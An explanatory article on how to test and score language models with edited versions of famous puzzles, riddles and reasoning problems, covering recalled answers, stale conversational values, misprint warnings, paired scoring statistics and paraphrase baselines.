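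Other solutions show that the model had read the edit. In one puzzle, four people with 20 kg of supplies want to cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg. The edit raises the limit to 300 kg, so they can cross together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated the total load as 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then claimed that they couldn't all go at once and planned five crossings. One crossing carried 170 kg, which exceeded the original limit, so Claude was using the new limit while following an old solution pattern.

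In another puzzle, the original answer is three ducks. The edited version has five ducks and a chicken. o1 noticed the word "chicken" but still answered three, inventing the explanation that "the chicken" was a duck with that nickname.

Recall can also produce an answer other than the original one. In one puzzle, a man in the dark has 53 socks in three colours. The original asks how many he must take out to be certain of a black pair, and the answer is 38. The edited version asks how many he needs to have one sock for each foot, and the answer is 2. o1 answered 4, which is the number that guarantees a matching pair and the solution to a different famous sock puzzle. This error is debatable, though, because many people would assume that the socks should match.

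### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found similar mistakes in newer models. The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each with a small edit. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, so the explanation is that a night has passed.

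Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people each answered three original riddles and three edited ones. The table's last column gives the share of the original riddles that each model could recite nearly word for word.

| | Riddles correct (%) | Edited riddles correct (%) | Riddles recited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
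| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the unedited riddles and the worst on the edited ones. It can very likely name the day that follows Sunday, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for the low score, even without a control item.

*The Riddle Riddle* and *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026), a study of Chinese riddles, both use people's scores to check whether a gap between two sets of items comes from difficulty. In the Chinese study, people did about equally well on well-known and newly written riddles, so a large gap in a model's scores probably has a cause other than difficulty. In *The Riddle Riddle*, people found the edited questions much easier, but the models did worse on them, which is the opposite of what difficulty would predict.

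The comparison doesn't show that people would resist a familiar answer, because the researchers excluded the eight responses from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had little to recall. Participants also saw both types of question in one sitting and could learn that some had no trick, whereas a model received each question separately.

Fascendini and colleagues scored the answers under two rules. The strict rule, chosen in advance, accepted one intended answer per question. When they read the responses, they found other answers that also made sense, so they added a more lenient rule and used it for their main results, including the table above. For example, the horse in the edited cowboy riddle could still be called Sunday, and the lenient rule accepts that answer. The old answer therefore remained defensible after the edit in this pair and at least one other.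 Even the lenient rule accepts only December 25 as the end of Christmas, although some people celebrate for twelve days.

The choice of rule affects people's scores more than it affects the main conclusion. Under the strict rule, people scored 36.7% on riddles and 77.4% on edited riddles. The models did worse on the edited riddles under both rules.

A more important limit is that none of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results describe quick answers. A model that reasoned through the question first might notice that there was nothing to explain.

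### Did the models remember the riddles?

Of the models' errors on edited riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. A model may have memorised the answer to that particular riddle, or it may have recognised the style of a riddle and looked for a trick even if it had never seen that one.

To measure memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. They scored the continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real ending, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim. They chose 40% because a shorter opening may not identify the riddle, while a longer one may leave only a stock phrase to complete, such as "How is that possible?"

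Models that could recite a riddle better were more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its edited version. When the recall score rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were multiplied by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on the edited version. An 85% chance of solving the original would rise to 89%, and a 50% chance of solving the edited version would fall to 43%.

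This is good evidence that recall contributes to the errors, but the effect is modest, and a model that has memorised the riddles does not necessarily fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered 86% of the edited ones correctly. *Reasoning or Memorization* points out that the gap in accuracy between familiar and new items can also understate memorisation, because a model that has memorised the familiar items and can also reason will do well on both.

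Expecting a trick may even be sensible, since nearly every text that looks like a riddle has one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether this is rational, because the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. That is a fair criticism of the answers, but the diagnosis still depends on whether a model expected a trick or remembered an answer. A tester could separate these explanations by inventing new riddles and removing their tricks. If a model still answered as if there were a trick, it could not be remembering the answer.

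Another way to test for recall is to compare the answers a model gives with and without written reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, selected school mathematics problems that three models could solve without writing out their reasoning. They then changed one number in each problem and let the models try ten times. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave the old answer in at least one attempt for 32% of the English problems when it answered directly, and for 20% when it could write out its reasoning.

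That reduction suggests the model could often do the new calculation but gave the old result when it had to answer at once. Even these rates overstate recall, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues also paraphrased the problems. The same model solved 81% of the English paraphrases directly and 99% with reasoning, so it didn't depend on the exact original wording.

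### Replacing everything familiar

If a model answers from memory when a text is familiar, a tester can make the text unfamiliar. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. It includes ten fictitious versions of each article, with the people, places, dates and numbers replaced by invented ones. Rules kept the texts consistent. For example, if an article mentioned 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, the new figures also had to add up.

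For questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the text, all nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on average. The wrong answers seldom seemed to come from reciting facts about the real world. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of them matched the answer for the real article. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, the figure was 2.0% of 325 errors.

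Familiar names therefore helped the models in some way, but they rarely caused them to repeat the real answer.

The contrast with the riddles probably arises because an edited riddle keeps nearly every word that could prompt the old answer, while a fully fictitious article keeps none of the original names. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the details in an article, accuracy fell until about half were replaced, then partly recovered. They attribute this to a conflict between what the models learned about the remaining real names and the altered details in the text.

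More reasoning did not remove the difference. Across all questions, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, lost 3.1 points on the fictitious versions at low effort and 4.4 at both medium and high effort. The differences between these losses were not statistically significant.

### Could the model have suspected a misprint?

People often misquote famous puzzles. If nine in ten users who type "15 purple chameleons" miscopied the number, a model that answers the well-known version will give most of them what they wanted. A test that counts this as a failure to read would be unfair, particularly if the prompt allows only a single answer, with no room to mention the discrepancy.

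Some edits in *RoR-Bench*, a Chinese benchmark from *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), can look like typos. In one original item, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question asks how many hours they need to meet. The answer is about 2.3. The edit changes one Chinese character so that the cars drive away from each other, and the new answer is that they never meet. But the question still asks how many hours they need to meet, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the character is wrong.

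Yan and colleagues tested the explanation directly by running 158 pairs of text questions with and without a warning that the problem was correct and that the model should follow its literal meaning. In another run, they also showed the model the original problem and its solution as an example. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model (2024 to early 2025) | Original | Edited | Edited, with warning | Edited, with warning and original |
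|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 41.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| o3-mini | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 | 38.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 29.0 |

Across all the models, scores fell from those on the original questions by an average of 52.0 points without the warning and 46.9 points with it. The warning recovered about a tenth of the loss on average, and a fifth for o1. The misprint explanation is therefore plausible for some answers, but most of the failures remain unexplained.

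The size of the effect is only a rough measure of how often models treated the edit as a misprint. A warning can also help by making a model read more carefully, and a model may continue to treat the edit as a misprint despite the warning.

The warning also lowered scores on the original questions by an average of 3.2 points, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Some models became too literal. For instance, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of "fair" and refused to commit to an answer. A tester who adds a warning therefore needs to run the original questions with it too.

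Showing the original as an example let the models compare the two versions, which should help if they had overlooked the edit. Together with the warning, it raised o1's score by about 20 points, but o1 still failed half the edited questions. *RoR-Bench* has no control with a new story, so some of the remaining failures could be due to a lack of ability, although most of the problems are elementary-school level.

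The models did worst on 32 edited questions that have no solution. o1 identified 13.8% of them as unsolvable and GPT-4.5 identified 13.1%. When the prompt included the warning and an example of another unsolvable problem, the scores rose to 41.3% and 58.1%. GPT-4.5 could apparently identify many unsolvable problems but had answered as if every question had a solution. DeepSeek R1 improved only from 3.1% to 11.3%. The example may also have led some models to reply "no solution" without checking, so a tester should also use the same prompt with solvable questions.

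The unpuzzles are some evidence against the misprint explanation. A model that took 300 kg for a misprint of 100 kg would not have planned a crossing with 170 kg on board, and a model correcting a misprint would not need to explain that a chicken was really a duck. The most useful reply to a suspicious edit would be to point out the difference from the famous version and then answer the question as written, because a model that silently gives the old answer leaves the user unable to tell what it assumed. Testers can let the model comment on the wording and record separately any reply that answers both versions.

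### When the old answer is still in the prompt

A model can also return to an old answer from earlier in the conversation. Suppose a user asks for gluten-free meals and later switches to a Mediterranean diet. If the model still suggests gluten-free meals, it has kept the old request. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this error "stale binding". Memory from training is an unlikely cause, because the old request is in the conversation. A suspected misprint is also unlikely, because the user stated the change openly.

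Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, gave 333 wrong answers on prompts that repeatedly changed the value of one variable, and 331 of them were old values of that variable. It answered almost perfectly on prompts of the same length without these changes, so length was not the main problem.

They then checked whether the model had lost the current value by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify that value from the model's internal numbers just before it answered. On dialogues where Qwen gave an old value, the probe assigned an average probability of 84.8% to the current one, out of 21 possible values. With randomly reassigned labels, that probability was only a few percent. A small Llama model gave similar results.

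The edit had therefore left a clear trace inside the model even when the model did not use it to choose the answer, so "overlooked" is too simple a description of these errors. A probe alone can't show why the trace went unused, since a classifier may read information that plays no part in the model's calculation.

Language models use attention to decide how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the next word. In Qwen, old values received a larger share of the attention when the model answered wrongly. Guo and colleagues tested whether this mattered by changing the attention directly. Each position j in the text has a score sⱼ, and its share of the attention is proportional to e raised to the power sⱼ. They replaced the scores as follows:

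- for the current value, sⱼ + β
- for an old value, sⱼ − β

This multiplies the ratio of attention on a current position to attention on an old one by e^(2β), which is about seven when β = 1. Old values also split the attention with the current one, which helps explain why repeated changes cause trouble. If four old values and the current one all have equal scores, the current value gets only a fifth of the attention that goes to the five.

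The table shows results for four small open models. The researchers adjusted β for each prompt in the first three and used a fixed β in the last. For comparison, they also tried restating the current value just before the question.

| Model | Correct before (%) | Attention changed (%) | Current value restated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
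| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

Changing the attention corrected most of the old-value errors in the first three models and kept at least 98% of the answers that were already right. Changing randomly chosen attention components or positions helped less. This is evidence that attention to old values causes many of these errors. However, changing the attention had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 14B. The explanation may not hold for every model, or the fixed value of β may have been unsuitable.

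The method can diagnose the failure but isn't a practical fix, because a program first has to find the current value in the conversation, and by then it already knows the answer. Testers also can't look inside most commercial models, but they can restate the changed detail instead. If the model then answers correctly, it could read and use the detail, so its failure on the ordinary item was not due to a general lack of skill. If it still fails, the cause remains unclear, as Llama's 65.4% shows.

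### A test of more recent models

The puzzle and riddle experiments used models from before the summer of 2026. Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, part of a family that OpenAI released on 9 July 2026, according to Futurium's *Beyond Benchmarks*. They gave it and Claude Opus 4.8 warehouse and software-release logs, each with 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots. The models had to give the final contents of one slot.

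GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although 9 of Claude's failures came from reaching the output limit. When the researchers gave the models the final contents of the slots instead of the full log, both answered all 40 questions correctly.

This control rules out trouble understanding the question or reading the result. It does not show that the models ignored updates, because removing all 2,048 operations also removes the work of keeping track of them. A model could take every update into account and still lose its place, which would be a lack of skill at long calculations rather than an ignored edit.

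A smaller experiment used a closer control. Claude answered 12 questions correctly on 17 logs in which some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them. It answered 16 correctly on control logs that had the same operations on the same lines but showed each effect where it happened. Both sets required about the same amount of tracking, so this comparison isolates the effect of delayed confirmation far better than the list of final contents does. With only 17 logs, though, the difference of four could be due to chance.

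## Scoring the pairs and reading the score

The same answers can give a model several quite different scores. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 pairs, each with a control item. The model gets 90 originals and 70 edited items right, and gets both right in 66 pairs.

| | Edited item right | Edited item wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
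| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model gave the old answer on 18 of the 24 items that it got right before the edit and wrong after it. It got both the original and the control item right in 84 pairs, and in 64 of those it also got the edited item right.

### Five scores from the same answers

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Edited accuracy | 70/100 = 70% | How often is the model right after the edit, for whatever reason? |
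| Pair consistency | 66/100 = 66% | How often can it handle both versions? |
| Accuracy given a correct original | 66/90 = 73.3% | If it could answer the original, how often does it also get the edited item right? |
| Controlled score | 64/84 = 76.2% | If it could answer both the original and the control, how often does it cope with the edit itself? |
| Old answer's share of the losses | 18/24 = 75% | How often does a loss look like an ignored edit? |

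The controlled score uses the same calculation as DICE, the score for the football reports. The control items also limit how many lost pairs a lack of skill can explain. The model got the control right in 20 (84 − 64) of the 24 lost pairs, so a lack of skill is a plausible explanation mainly for the other 4.

The old answer's share of the losses depends on how many answers are possible. With four options, a model that picked its wrong answers at random would give the old answer a third of the time, or on about 8 of the 24 items, so 18 is a strong sign that the tested model ignored edits. On yes-or-no questions, every wrong answer to an edited item is the old answer, so the share is always 100% and can't show whether the model ignored edits.

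Scores that leave pairs out can also make a model look much better than it is. *Euston* (2026) reports on a model trained to tell sound mathematical statements from corrupted ones. The model gave the two members of a pair different verdicts in only 41% of 200 pairs, and it was right in 84.1% of those. Counting each tie as half a point gives 64.0%. Pair consistency, which gives no credit for ties, would be about 34%. Anyone who reports a conditional score should also report how many pairs it covers.

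### What guessing would score

As with HELM's contrast sets, a model that always says "yes" to pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers gets half of the items right but none of the pairs. Guessing by coin toss gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

The chance level can differ from a quarter. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark of paired and grouped decisions, reports that uniform guessing would get 16.1% of its core groups wholly right, and lists such a baseline beside the models' scores. It also checks whether a model gives a higher probability to "yes" on the item where "yes" is correct. A model that gives "yes" 86% on that item and 84% on the other passes this check. It still answers "yes" to both, because it responded to the edit too weakly to change its answer.

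Chance levels are harder to work out when the answers depend on each other. Each item in Winoground, a test of image understanding, has two images and two captions that use much the same words. The model scores all four combinations, and it passes if both correct combinations score higher than both wrong ones. Four random scores can come in 24 orders, and 4 of those meet this condition, so the chance level is 1/6, as *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) states.

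*Test-Time Matching* (2025) argues that this strict rule systematically underestimates models, and proposes scoring how well a model matches the images to the captions as a group. There are only two ways to match two images to two captions, so guessing succeeds half the time under the new rule. Some of the improvement in scores comes from this higher chance level.

### Why larger sets lower the score

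A model that gets each item right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets 81% of pairs entirely right (0.9²), 59% of sets of five and 35% of sets of ten, though its ability is the same in each case. The chance level also falls as sets get larger. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) gives credit only for entirely correct sets, so the chance level is 6.25% for four yes-or-no questions and 0.39% for eight.

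Real errors tend to cluster, so scores usually fall more slowly than this. The BoolQ contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues averaged nearly five edited questions each. Given its accuracy on single questions, the model would have answered every question correctly in roughly 17% of the sets if its errors had been independent. It did so in 59%, so its errors must have been concentrated in some of the sets.

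A tester can compare datasets with different set sizes by pairing each original with one edited item at a time and averaging the results within each set, so that every score is based on pairs.

### Testing whether the drop could be chance

In the example, accuracy fell by 20 points because the model lost 24 items after the edit and gained 4. The other 72 pairs, with both answers right or both wrong, don't affect the difference. If the edit didn't affect accuracy, losses and gains would be equally likely.

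McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for that. With b losses and c gains, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here it gives (24 − 4 − 1)² / 28 = 12.9. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003.

When there are fewer than about 25 losses and gains in total, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the exact calculation when comparing a Yiddish language model with Llama. For the example, the exact probability is about 0.0002. With five or fewer losses and gains in total, the exact test can never be significant, because even a five-to-none split has a probability of 0.0625.

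The same test can compare two models. In that case b is the number of pairs that only the first model gets wholly right, and c is the number that only the second does.

A non-significant difference in accuracy doesn't show that a model is stable. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) asked models who was in front of whom in a line of people. They then reworded the clues, for example from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original wording and 72.0% on the new one, which is not a significant difference. But it got 278 questions right only in the original wording and 314 only in the new one, which together make up a third of all pairs.

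McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten edits of one original violate this assumption, because a model that misunderstands the original may fail them all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this dependence by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases when it estimates uncertainty.

### Asking the same question more than once

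A model can give different answers to the same question. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives an example using flawed questions, which a model should reject. In one family of 18 such questions, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 on the first run and 8 when asked the same questions again. Although the totals were similar, it gave the same verdict on only 11 questions, so it must have switched from rejecting to accepting on four and from accepting to rejecting on three.

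A model's inconsistency between attempts can distort pair scores a lot. Suppose a model answers each question correctly in 80% of attempts, both before and after the edit. In a single run of 100 pairs, it would on average get 64 pairs wholly right, 16 right only before the edit and 16 right only after it. The 16 apparent losses come from the model's inconsistency, though a reader might blame the edit. The remedy is to ask each question several times and compare the average success rates before and after the edit.

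Repetition also makes smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and prediction variance comes from the model's changing answers. Averaging K independent answers to each question divides the prediction variance by K but leaves the data variance unchanged. Wang estimates how large a difference between two typical models, each with about 50% accuracy, must be to be significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The difference must be about 11 points if the results are not paired by problem, 8 points if they are paired, and between 2 and 4 points if they are both paired and averaged.

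### Comparing the edit with a harmless one

An edit changes the wording as well as the fact that the tester has in mind, and a model may react to the wording alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that a targeted edit needs a baseline, namely the change in output after an edit that should make no difference. Their procedure is:

1. Make the targeted edit, such as swapping a patient's gender, and measure how much the output changes.
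2. Paraphrase the original without changing its meaning, altering about the same share of its tokens (words or parts of words), and measure again.
3. Test whether the first change is larger than the second.

The size of a paraphrase affects how often the model changes its answer. On one medical question, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 6% of cases when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they altered 60%. Comparing a large targeted edit with a tiny harmless one would therefore exaggerate the effect of the targeted edit.

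The researchers compared several measures of change:

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | How often the answer changes | It misses changes in confidence |
| Mutual information and the phi coefficient | How closely answers before and after the edit go together across the dataset | They fail when nearly all answers are the same |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon divergence | How far the probabilities of the possible answers move on each question | They need the model's probabilities and don't show a direction |
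| Regression coefficient | The average size and direction of the shift | It needs an edit with two opposite directions |

For probabilities P before the edit and Q after it, with M as their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer doesn't flip, but the divergence is about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations, the two divergences detected real effects far more often than flip rate, mutual information or phi did.

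Using paraphrasing as a baseline changed the conclusions considerably. On 919 medical exam questions where gender should not matter, swapping the gender flipped 14.9% of a small DeepSeek model's answers and paraphrasing flipped 14.1%, which was not a significant difference. For a larger model the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference.

Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of 100 patient cases, which had reported that gender and writing style affect models' medical advice. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, two Llama models and five measures. Only 5 were significant, and all 5 involved the smaller model and the edit that added colourful language.

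Comparing the edits only with repeated sampling would have been a weaker check. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit produced more change than repeated sampling of the unedited prompt, but in 12 of those 14 it did not produce significantly more change than paraphrasing. The two checks also used different statistics, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

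The method can still find real effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after paraphrasing. This check is close to an equivariance test, since the swap changes the correct answer. In another experiment, two Qwen3 models decided whether biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The models were usually so confident that the shift rarely changed their answers, and the larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the baseline.

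A result that does not exceed the baseline is weak evidence that an edit had no effect, because a test with 100 cases can miss small effects and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning inflates the baseline. The researchers found that none of 14 changes to a person's gender, race or age in a set of decision scenarios exceeded the baseline, although one moved the log-odds by a full point on average. A shift that always favours one group is a bias even if paraphrases cause shifts of the same size, because those may go in both directions and largely cancel out.

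Most of these experiments are invariance tests, because the edit should not change the answer. In equivariance testing, the baseline matters most when any changed output counts as a success, as in the study of edited LeetCode problems. A test that requires the new answer is harder to pass by accident, but harmless edits still help explain its failures. If the model in the 100-pair example also lost 8 of its 90 correct answers after a paraphrase of similar size, sensitivity to wording could account for about a third of the 24 losses.

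### Reporting both kinds of error

Suppose two models answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A tester then gives them a paraphrase of each question and a version whose correct answer is the opposite.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased items right | 95% | 65% |
| Changed items right | 65% | 95% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

Model A changes its answer on 65% of the changed items and 5% of the paraphrases, so it often keeps an answer it should change. Model B changes its answer on 95% of the changed items and 35% of the paraphrases, so it often changes an answer it should keep. Subtracting the paraphrase rate from the changed-item rate also hides this difference, because the result is 60 points for both models.

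Which model is better depends on what users send. If nine in ten variants only reword the question, model A is wrong on 8% of all variants and model B on 32%. If nine in ten change its meaning, the figures are reversed. A report should therefore give separate error rates for rewordings and for changes in meaning.

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) report real figures of this kind in *Beyond Surface Forms*. They translated logic problems into symbols, swapped one operator, such as "or" for "and", and had a solver compute the answer. A language model then edited the original sentence to match the new operator. Some of these edits changed the answer and others didn't, so the harmless edits were much like the meaning-changing ones. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and the old-answer rate.

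| Dataset and model | Answer unchanged | Answer changed | Old-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 27.5% |
| FOLIO, Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 15.9% |
| Logical Deduction, Gemma 3 27B | +2.8 | −13.0 | 13.1% |
| Logical Deduction, Qwen3 4B | −0.7 | −0.3 | 3.4% |

On FOLIO, both models handled operator swaps that didn't change the answer but lost about 23 points on swaps that did, a drop that an invariance test alone would have missed. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have lost points because it found the changed items difficult rather than because it repeated the old answer, since it gave the old answer less often. But FOLIO has only three possible answers, so half of all random errors on the changed items would match the old answer anyway.

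Small changes in accuracy can also hide unstable answers in equivariance tests. In a related experiment on FOLIO, one answer-preserving edit raised Gemma's accuracy from 81.2% to 82.1%, but its answers to 16% of the edited questions switched between right and wrong.

### A checklist for published results

- **Labels:** Who or what supplied the new answers, and did anyone recheck the items that models failed?
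- **Counts:** Does the paper say how many pairs were both right, both wrong, lost and gained?
- **Missing pairs:** If a score covers only some of the pairs, how many does it leave out, and why?
- **Chance:** What would guessing score, and what would always giving the same answer score?
- **Set size:** Do the sets being compared contain the same number of items?
- **Skill:** Could the model answer a control item with the same logic or the same new answer?
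- **Noise:** Did the researchers ask each question more than once, and do their error margins treat edits of one original as related?
- **Baseline:** How much did the output change after harmless edits of similar size?
- **Both errors:** Does the paper report separately how often the model changed its answer when it shouldn't have, and how often it failed to give the new answer?
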